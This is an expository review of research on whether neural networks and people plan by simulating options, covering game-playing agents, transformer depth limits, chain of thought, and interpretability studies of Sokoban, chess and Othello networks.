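A stored strategy can work in a new domain if it takes the domain's rules as input, so it is not always true that a new domain has no stored answers. Suppose two players take turns removing one to three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four, so with 18 stones you take two. If the rules now allow up to four stones, you leave a multiple of five, so you take three. A player who knows the general formula (leave a multiple of one more than the maximum)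 can put in the new maximum and find the move by division. The policies in the Atari experiment did not take the rules as input.

A player may also be able to play well without choosing the right action every time. In tic-tac-toe, the centre square lies on four lines, each corner on three and each edge square on two. A newcomer who prefers squares on many lines will play respectably, and can use the same preference on larger boards. This preference will sometimes lead to the wrong move, but beginners only need to play reasonably well at first and can improve with practice.

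Even when a system works out consequences, it may not represent separate options. To throw a ball 10 metres at an angle of 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance and the height of the hand, you need a speed of √(9.8 × 10), or about 9.9 metres per second. Someone could find this by imagining throws at different speeds, but rearranging the formula for the distance gives the answer directly. That calculation uses the relationship between speed and distance without comparing different throws.

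These examples refute the claim that simulation is always necessary, but they don't show how often such shortcuts exist. The sliding puzzle has no obvious formula, and a general system would face many problems like it.

### An agent that writes theories of games

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built EMPA, an agent whose design largely follows the necessity argument. EMPA starts with a language for describing what kinds of object a simple video game contains, how they move, what happens when two of them touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the description that best explains what it has seen. It plans how to bring about contacts it has not yet observed, and it uses its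 most probable description as a simulator to search for winning moves.

Tsividis and colleagues compared it with 300 people on 90 games, each played by 20 people. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could identify a key, say, by its shape. They calculated learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per step. For example, winning all five levels in 500 steps gives 1 × 5/500 = 0.01.

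EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. On 67 games, people were more than 100 times as efficient as DDQN, a network that learns by trial and error without a model of the game. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had not won the other three after a million steps.

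Much of this gap comes from what each system started with. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and the games were written in the language it used for its hypotheses. DDQN started with no knowledge and was still moving at random by the time people had finished. Tsividis and colleagues say they did not intend DDQN as a serious account of how people learn.

Their tests of weakened versions of EMPA are more informative. A version that explored mostly at random failed badly in games where the player had to do several things in sequence before discovering how to win. Versions without some of the planning guides, such as subgoals, could not complete even one level of certain games. Knowing how objects behave was therefore not enough without an efficient search. But all the versions still searched, so the tests don't show whether an agent could have turned the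 same knowledge into good moves without searching. Tsividis and colleagues accept that systems with less built-in structure might do as well, though they suspect such systems would at least benefit from separating learning from planning.

### How far ahead people look

If people simulate because they lack stored answers, they should simulate most in games that are new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied beginners at 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, almost all new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, saw an empty board, and estimated how likely a draw was and which player had the advantage.

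A model that plays about six imaginary games matched people's judgements best. At each turn it looks one move ahead, favours moves that advance its own line or block the opponent's, and chooses partly at random. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, and no model could be expected to exceed about 82% because the human data were inconsistent. A model that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65%, Monte Carlo tree search for 60% and random play for 47%.

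The result supports the view that people simulate when a game is new, since even one-move look-ahead counts as explicit reasoning. But the simulation is shallow, and people also rely heavily on general rules of thumb.

People search more deeply with practice. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied people playing four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted each person's moves with a model that scores positions by simple patterns and searches a tree of continuations. The estimated planning depth was four to six moves, but it was lower when the model stopped searching once its choice was unlikely to change. In an eye-tracking experiment, the squares the model considered resembled those people looked at (average correlation 0.54).

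Thirty people played five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer patterns for 46. Practised players were also better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising patterns better lets them evaluate more positions in the same time. In a separate experiment, people given 20 seconds a move instead of five planned deeper but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns.

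In these players, stored knowledge and simulation grew together, although the necessity argument treats them as alternatives. Knowledge of the game made simulation faster and narrower. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes human planning as efficient because it concentrates on relatively few options.

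### What happens when a language model learns from its prompt

Language models learn from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. If they do this without comparing anything, few-shot learning does not in itself need explicit reasoning.

In Chollet's explanation, the model retrieves one of the millions of small text-processing functions it memorised in training, and fails when none of them is suitable. He made an exception for systems that search or keep learning while they work on a problem, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Byrnes guessed in 2020 that a transformer approximates probabilistic inference, with each layer performing roughly one round in which competing hypotheses adjust to one another. He expected the approximation to fail outside the range of the training data.

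Training pushes a network to approximate Bayesian inference. In the example where the hidden rule was either "add 2" or "double", the best prediction for 3 after seeing only that 2 becomes 4 is a 50% chance of 5 and a 50% chance of 6. A network trained on thousands of such problems lowers its average error by giving these probabilities, whether or not it represents the two rules separately.

Attention can also reproduce a step of gradient descent inside a forward pass. Suppose a simple model predicts y = w × x, with w starting at zero, and the prompt contains two examples: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 4. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences, one step of size 0.2 gives

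w = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2,

so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The same prediction can be written as

0.2 × [2 × (1×3) + 4 × (2×3)] = 6.

The second version weights each example's y in proportion to the product of its x and the new x. A simplified attention layer computes this kind of weighted sum, so it can give the same answer as a step of training without calculating w. This proves that attention can learn this way, but not that large language models do.

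None of these mechanisms compares actions. Continuing a pattern doesn't require that, because anyone who knows the rule can apply it to get the answer. But in the sliding puzzle, someone who knows the rule still has to find the ten pushes that solve it. Learning from a prompt is therefore evidence that a system can discover rules without simulating options, but weaker evidence that it can use those rules to act well.

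### AdA

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tested fast learning in tasks that require action. The team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world where objects change when they meet. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might produce a purple cube, and AdA often had to discover such rules for itself. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world then reset, but AdA kept its memory of earlier attempts. Its weights did not change during a test, so any improvement had to come from that memory.

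AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 test tasks that it had not trained on. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose about as steeply as those of human players, though lag hampered some of the players. In one task, AdA tried different combinations of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end, and after finding one that worked, repeated it more efficiently.

AdA's program runs no search when it chooses an action. A transformer reads the history of attempts, and a policy picks the next action from the transformer's output. Training did involve a little simulation. AdA learned to predict rewards, values and its own actions up to four steps ahead, and the training program used one-step predictions to compute some of its targets. Still, AdA is good evidence that a system can master new tasks within minutes without a built-in planner.

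It could do so because the tasks were only partly new. AdA had never seen their particular rules, but it had learned to deal with unknown rules by combining things, remembering the results, and not repeating mistakes. Learning this took a lot of training. The training program selected tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and agents that trained on a pool of 200 million did worse. AdA's 100 billion training steps amount to more than a century of play at normal speed. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which describes a faster set of similar environments, says one training run takes five weeks. Byrnes noted that humans, too, learn quickly only after spending years building up their models of the world.

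AdA's failures suggest limits on how far its strategies carry over. Human players could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA, which had almost never encountered that situation in training, could not. The humans may have simulated the result of pushing with the tool, or they may have drawn on a lifetime of using tools. AdA's method is also uncertain, because we can't tell from its scores whether its transformer compares options in its activations before each move.

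## Can a transformer carry out a search in one pass?

AdA's transformer can only have compared options before each move if a single forward pass can carry out such a comparison. Two people argued in 2020 about how much a forward pass can compute, and theorists have since proved several results about it.

### A factor of a million

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes imagined training a generic recurrent network, one that feeds its activations back into itself, on a task that rewards discovering Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Such a network can in principle emulate any algorithm, but Byrnes thought it would have to use its parallel arithmetic to imitate a step-by-step computer and run the search on that. He guessed this might be a million times less efficient than hand-written code. At that rate, a one-second search would take eleven and a half days. He had no measurements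 to support the figure and little confidence in it.

The commenter gwern replied that networks can already plan in purely neural form, citing TreeQN, which builds a tree of possible actions inside the network and runs on ordinary hardware without any such slowdown. This refutes the idea that neural arithmetic is hopelessly bad at tree search. But people designed the tree into TreeQN, so it is not evidence that a generic network would develop one by itself. gwern also argued that search is unnecessary, because a network with enough extra size or training plays just as well without it. Jones's exchange rate in Hex supports this for a small game, but a network can choose the same moves as a search without carrying one out.

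Byrnes responded by narrowing his claim about inefficiency to particular architectures. He suspected that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how long it can deliberate, a question theorists can study directly.

### Following 64 links

Within a forward pass, each layer can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones. It processes all the positions in the text at the same time. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation, but it doesn't increase the number of steps that can build on one another.

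Suppose 65 boxes each contain a note naming another box, and you want to know where you end up after following 64 notes. A person working alone would have to open 64 boxes in turn, because each note reveals only the next box. If each layer of a transformer followed one note, the transformer would need 64 layers.

With a clerk at every box, six rounds are enough. In the first round, each clerk goes to the box named in their own note, reads the original note there, and replaces their own note with a copy. Every note now names the box two links ahead. Each further round doubles this distance, to 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 links. The clerks read 65 × 6 = 390 notes instead of 64, but they work at the same time, and attention can do this kind of parallel look-up.

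So layers and reasoning steps don't match one to one. The trick works because two links join into one longer link, and not every calculation has steps that combine this way. In MCTS, the path of each play-out depends on the visit counts left by earlier play-outs, and there is no obvious way to merge 800 of them into ten rounds. A single pass is therefore unlikely to run AlphaZero's search as written, although it could run a different search that works in parallel.

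### The class TC⁰

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, networks of simple gates that each turn some bits (zeros and ones) into one bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as *n*³.
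- The gates may include threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) a given number of their inputs are 1. For the input 110011, a gate that checks for at most three ones outputs 0, because there are four.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the network's numerical precision in bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, a modest assumption since real networks use 16 or 32 bits whatever the length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

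To conclude that a transformer can't solve a problem in one pass, we also have to assume that the problem lies outside TC⁰, which usually depends on a widely held conjecture. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also list a standard formal version of AI planning among such problems, under similar assumptions.

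They add that the result applies only to large enough inputs and, in general, only to perfect solutions. It doesn't rule out that a 96-layer model could follow 64 links, or solve most planning problems of the size people meet in practice. They also suggest that the limit results from parallelism. Transformers are practical to train at large scale because they process all positions at once, and any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

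### How far a given depth reaches

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can solve some important problems at any input length if its depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of that length. One is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path joins two points in a network of links. The transformer first records, for every pair of points, whether a path of at most one link joins them. Each round then doubles the path length it can detect by checking every possible midpoint. A network of 64 points takes six rounds. With two layers per round and 18 others, the transformer needs 18 + 2 × 6 = 30 layers.

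By the same formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion, which Merrill and Sabharwal call "practically unbounded". That is true of the depth, but their construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens of working space. This comes to 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, which would make the input impossibly long.

They also trained transformers on a task like tracking five cups through a series of shuffles. A network with 6 layers and a width of 512 (it keeps 512 numbers for each token) could track about 23 shuffles with at least 95% accuracy. According to the trends they fitted, doubling the width would raise this to about 30, while increasing the depth to 24 layers would raise it to about 310. Doubling the number of shuffles took roughly five more layers.

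These results support Byrnes's narrower claim. A transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input length, so widening the network is an impractical way to do long serial calculations. But adding a modest amount of depth to the same basic design is enough for connectivity and the cups. Logarithmic depth probably isn't enough for the hardest problems in P, which include solving linear equations.

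Board games add another difficulty because the input doesn't list the positions that could follow from the current one. In the connectivity problem, the input lists every point and link, so the network has a place to store what it works out about each of them. In chess, with about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 30⁶ = 729 million ways to play the next six moves, far too many for one pass to represent separately. A network searching within a pass would have to consider only a few promising lines, as AlphaZero's search does.

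### Writing down intermediate steps

A chain of thought removes the limit in a different way, because the model runs another pass after each token it writes, and each pass can build on the earlier ones. A model following 64 links could write down the name of each box in turn, so each pass would need only one look-up.

How much this helps depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of *n* tokens:

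| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Problems that need a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the cups |
| About *n*² | Also whether a path of one-way links joins two points |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, if there is no limit on the number of tokens it can write. In the proof, each written token records one step of the machine, and attention looks up what the machine stored earlier. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and slightly modifies the standard transformer design.

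In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed that precision stays fixed however long the input is, as it does in practice. Under this assumption, a transformer without intermediate steps is weaker still and can't even take a majority vote over a long enough input. With *T* intermediate steps, it can evaluate any circuit of *T* gates by writing down the gates' outputs one at a time. They also trained transformers on three tasks thought to require serial work: combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. A few layers were enough with a chain of thought, but without one the networks needed many layers or failed.

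Byrnes had doubted that a written scratchpad would help much. He suggested that GPT-3 might need 30 of its 96 layers to absorb a new idea again on the pass after writing it down, leaving too few to build on it. A commenter asked why the other 66 wouldn't be enough. The theorems support the commenter's objection for procedures with a compact written record, because each pass only has to read the record and carry out one small step. They are less informative about ideas that are hard to put into a few words. Byrnes's example was inventing a gadget, which might take 500 insights that depend on one another.

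These theorems show that suitable weights exist. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies to every transformer, however it was trained. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with filler text, its accuracy can be no higher than the best a fixed-depth circuit could achieve. The researchers tested this with four-layer transformers on a task like the one with the cups. With their chains, the models solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the chains, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. The models therefore needed the written steps, but those steps were not explicit reasoning, since tracking cups involves no choice between options.

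### What training finds

A transformer may never learn to search, even if some setting of its weights would let it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths through networks of one-way links. Each problem gave the links, a start and a goal, and the model had to output the next point on a path to the goal in a single pass. The researchers measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps the model has to search from the start to find the goal.

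In one experiment, researchers trained six-layer models on 883 million problems with up to 41 points. Randomly generated problems usually require a look-ahead of only one or two steps, and a model trained on them had low accuracy on problems that required five. Another model was trained on problems designed to prevent shortcuts, with look-aheads spread evenly from 1 to 20, and it was almost perfect on every test. When the look-aheads in training stopped at 12, the model could solve problems that required 13 or 14 steps, but no more.

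Saparov and colleagues then examined how the successful models worked. For each point, the model's activations held a set of points that could be reached from it. Each layer merged these sets, so their size could double from one layer to the next. This procedure explained almost all the problems the researchers analysed, and they did not find it in an untrained network. The procedure comes close to the definition of explicit reasoning. The options are the points next to the start, the sets serve as predictions of where each option leads, and the model picks one that leads to the goal. It does this in one pass, exploring from every point at once instead of running one play-out after another.

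Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer model 14 times on each size of problem, starting from different random weights each time. As the networks of links grew, the share of runs that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero. Making the model larger did not reliably help on problems with up to 31 points.

Saparov and colleagues also let models work in written steps, using depth-first search, which follows one branch to a dead end and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough to learn this at every problem size tested, but training became harder as the problems grew. Larger models learned from fewer examples but used more computation overall. They concluded that standard training is unlikely to produce robust search just by scaling up, though much larger models, a better order of training examples or a different architecture might change this. All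 their models were tiny compared with language models, so the experiments are weak evidence about models of that size.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a case where the training data caused the failure. They trained a two-layer transformer to tell which points were connected in random networks of 20 points. It was almost perfect on new networks of the same kind, but almost always failed on a network made of two separate chains of ten points each. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers and no negative weights can perfectly handle distances up to 3ᴸ links, but no further. Two layers can therefore handle nine links, the length of each chain, so the model had enough depth.

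It had learned a shortcut instead, predicting that two points are connected if both have many links. Some training examples contained paths longer than nine links, which two layers could not solve with the correct algorithm, so training on them rewarded the shortcut. When the researchers removed these examples, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned a method that also worked on the chains. A model trained only on short paths, however, failed on longer ones that were within its capacity. These experiments used networks of at most 64 points, so they don't show that better data would overcome the difficulty Saparov and colleagues found as they made their problems larger.

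Two papers from 2026 prove that a transformer can learn through training to do depth-first search by writing out one step at a time. In one of them, *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, a transformer trains first on trees one level deep and then on trees two levels deep. After the first stage, its success rate still falls exponentially as trees get deeper, but after the second it can search trees much deeper than any it trained on.

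*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies graphs that can contain loops and dead ends, so the model has to keep track of the points it has visited. The paper proves that two layers can search these graphs efficiently, while a single layer would need far more width. Given suitable examples, training finds the two-layer solution, which then works on new graphs. Extra layers let the model look further ahead before each written step. With *k* layers (*k* ≥ 3), it can check whether a branch reaches the goal within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps. That is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten.

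Both proofs rely on simplified transformers and carefully chosen training problems. Language models train on text that nobody has arranged in this way, so the proofs show that training can produce a search, but not that it has done so in any particular model.

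## Do game-playing networks learn to look ahead without a search program?

A small transformer can learn to search if researchers choose its training problems carefully. To find out whether networks that play real games have also learned to search, researchers run them without a search program and study how they compute a move from the input. Games suit this work because the rules determine what each move leads to, and because a finished game or a chess engine provides the later moves to look for in the network's computation.

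### Three ways to detect look-ahead

The simplest test is to let a network run for several extra steps before its first move and check whether it then plays better. A table of stored moves wouldn't play better with extra steps, so an improvement means that the network uses them to compute something, though the test doesn't show what.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations, such as where a box will go next. Suppose the activations at one square of a board are 2 and 1. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies them by a pair of weights and adds the results. If the weights are (1, −1) for "right" and (0, 2) for "up", the scores are 1 and 2, so the probe outputs "up". When a probe is accurate, the activations probably contain information about the future. But the probe may be doing the predicting itself, so researchers compare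 it with probes given only the board, or only the activations of a network with random weights. Even if the activations do contain the information, the network may not use it.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the information the probe finds by changing the activations. Adding the probe's weights for "right" changes the activations to 3 and 0, so the probe now scores "right" at 3 and "up" at 0. If the box then goes right, the activations helped to determine the move. Researchers can also set activations to zero, or replace them with activations from a run on a different board, which is called patching. Large changes can put a network into a state that never arises in normal play, and its behaviour there may mean little. Even a clear result does not show whether the network compared possible future moves.

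### An agent that solves box puzzles

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained an agent built from standard neural network parts to play this game (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, which run three times before every move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The stored numbers carry over to the next move, so the agent can continue an unfinished calculation. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and had no simulator or search program.

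Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time. After a billion training steps, their agent solved 99% of levels it had not trained on. It had trained with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% with seven. Adding idle steps at the start of a level raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. These results are consistent with planning, but a large enough set of rules of thumb might also produce them.

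### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues therefore trained probes on an agent of this kind. For every square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another made a similar prediction about the agent's movements. Each probe used only the 32 activations belonging to its square, yet these probes far outperformed probes that read the board directly. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, most joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

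As the network ran, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. In another, it swapped the boxes' targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, its decoded plan came to match its later moves more closely. They also examined copies of the network saved during training, and found that extra time reliably helped only after the plans had become readable. This is a correlation, but it links the gain in performance to the plans.

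In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and could read at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Giving the agent six extra steps of computation raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels where those steps made the difference, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The added time seems to have helped mainly by preventing hasty moves that made the level unsolvable.

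The agent also gained time by itself, although nobody had programmed it to. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though it lost 0.1 points with every step, and most of this circling served to give the network time. To check whether the circles were accidents, Taufeeque and colleagues compared them with other moments at the same stage of a level. On a scale from 0 to 100, the decoded plans scored 51 at the start of a circle and 68 elsewhere, and they improved faster during circles (by 0.96 points a step against 0.60). Giving the agent six idle steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent still followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% of levels.

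### What happens when researchers edit the plan

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Edits to the third layer made the agent solve 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels by the long route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the edits had changed more than the next step.

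Those levels were simple and hand-made. On standard difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box with an edit in only 49.3% of cases. Some of the failures are signs of planning, because the agent resisted pushes that would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Edits to the agent's own walking direction worked in just 7.1% of cases, which suggests that the plan consists mainly of routes for boxes and that the agent chooses its steps to fit those routes.

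### How a route grows

Probes reveal that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the process in the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, which they call channels. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 20 that track the routes of boxes. One of these has high values on squares from which a box will move right.

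Suppose a box stands in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 5. The input first activates the "right" channel at the box. The layer's weights then copy this activation to column 3, while other weights work backwards from the target and activate column 4. Together, these activations form a complete route of three pushes. Weaker connections from the "right" channel to the "down" and "up" channels let a route turn when it can't continue straight. At a wall the activation becomes negative, and the same connections carry the negative value back, erasing the route so another can take its place.

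The weights that extend a route encode where a push takes a box. They amount to part of a world model, although nobody trained the network to predict anything about boxes. To check that the channels mattered, the researchers erased the information that channels carried from one step to the next. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 channels that held routes, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent that had trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random weights.

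### Future moves in a chess network

The Sokoban agent's design mirrors the level's layout square by square, and its layers run in a loop. Leela Chess Zero's network is a transformer with 15 layers, 109 million parameters and no loop. It normally guides a tree search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied it with the search switched off in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can tell which activations belong to which square. It was trained to imitate the results of tree searches. Anticipating later moves would help with that, but the network's design contains no procedure for doing so.

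Most chess positions don't require look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that were likely to. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules might be enough for those. They also discarded the ones that Leela's network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect its activations to contain the right continuation. This left 22,500 puzzles. The results therefore apply to hard tactical positions that the network solves, and may not hold for its play in general.

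In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6. To test this, the researchers altered the board slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly changed. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations of one square at a time with those from the altered board.

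On average, patching the square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, patching even the most influential other square had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

Information about the third move also has to reach the square of the first. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first's. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights in each run. Zeroing the one weight that linked these two squares did far more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. In the example, blocking the rook heads from passing on information from h4 would hide what a rook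 there attacks. In 60% of puzzles, such interventions lowered the odds of the correct move by as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. The network apparently works out some consequences of a piece standing on a square before the piece has moved there.

A probe correctly predicted the third move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Probes for the seventh move were much less accurate than those for nearer moves, but still more accurate than probes on a random network.

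Cruz also found that the mechanism depended heavily on the pattern of moves. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the next move went to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice, and much less when all three moves went to different squares. The head responded to the same pattern when it occurred later in the line, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But a general look-ahead procedure should not need a capture on a particular square, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

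### Correct solutions that the last layer overrides

A network might look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases by passing Leela's activations after each layer straight to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a choice of move for every layer. The choices were weak through most of the network, with an Elo rating of 1,082 after eleven of the fifteen layers, and then improved quickly to 2,268 after the last layer.

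In many puzzles, however, the winning move appeared in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using criteria close to Jenner's, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

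The network still looked ahead in these positions. The square of the third move still had an outsized effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so only that layer's feed-forward block could have displaced it.

The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. Using measures such as king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Applying this change just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

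The 71.7% figure is probably too high an estimate of how many solutions had been overridden. In the general set, the same change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Aggressive moves often solve puzzles, so making the network more aggressive helps even when there is no earlier solution to restore. Overriding would explain the higher rate for forgotten puzzles, but those puzzles may also have been easier.

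The training objective doesn't seem to cause these failures. When the researchers ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. They conclude that the network's caution works well in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. Look-ahead is therefore one influence on the network's move, and others can outweigh it.

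### Networks as collections of rules of thumb

On a rival account, a network that seems to look ahead really holds many local rules, each covering a small pattern, and its move results from adding up their effects. The best-studied evidence comes from Othello, in which a player places a piece and flips any line of opposing pieces trapped between it and another of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without being given the rules or a board. Probes could still read the positions of the pieces from its activations, and editing those activations could change which moves it predicted. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models all learned the layout of the board from Othello games.

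A network can represent the board and still compute it from rules of thumb. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier research. If the opponent has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is often right, but it fails when the opponent has no piece at the far end of the row, because then nothing flips.

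To see how common rule-like neurons are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the answers explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the rule-like neurons with these question trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons altogether. They also tried removing only the neurons for a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, they found that the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore affect the specific moves their patterns make legal, but something else in the model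 usually keeps those moves available. More than half the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short rule, and Singh and colleagues cite other work on circuits that track flipped pieces from turn to turn without following such rules.

Othello-GPT is also limited evidence about look-ahead, because it was trained on random legal moves. Which moves are legal depends only on the current board, so training never rewarded it for anticipating later moves. Its neurons show that a network can rely on local rules when those are enough for its task.

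A commenter in an online discussion of the Othello findings made a more general reply. An algorithm that runs in parallel can look like a mass of unrelated local checks, just as no single gate in a circuit that adds two numbers looks like addition. In the Sokoban agent, for example, the rule "if a box goes right from this square, it will be on the next one" is as local as any in Othello-GPT, but applying it repeatedly across the board builds whole routes. Local rules inside a network therefore aren't evidence against search until researchers have worked out how the rules combine.

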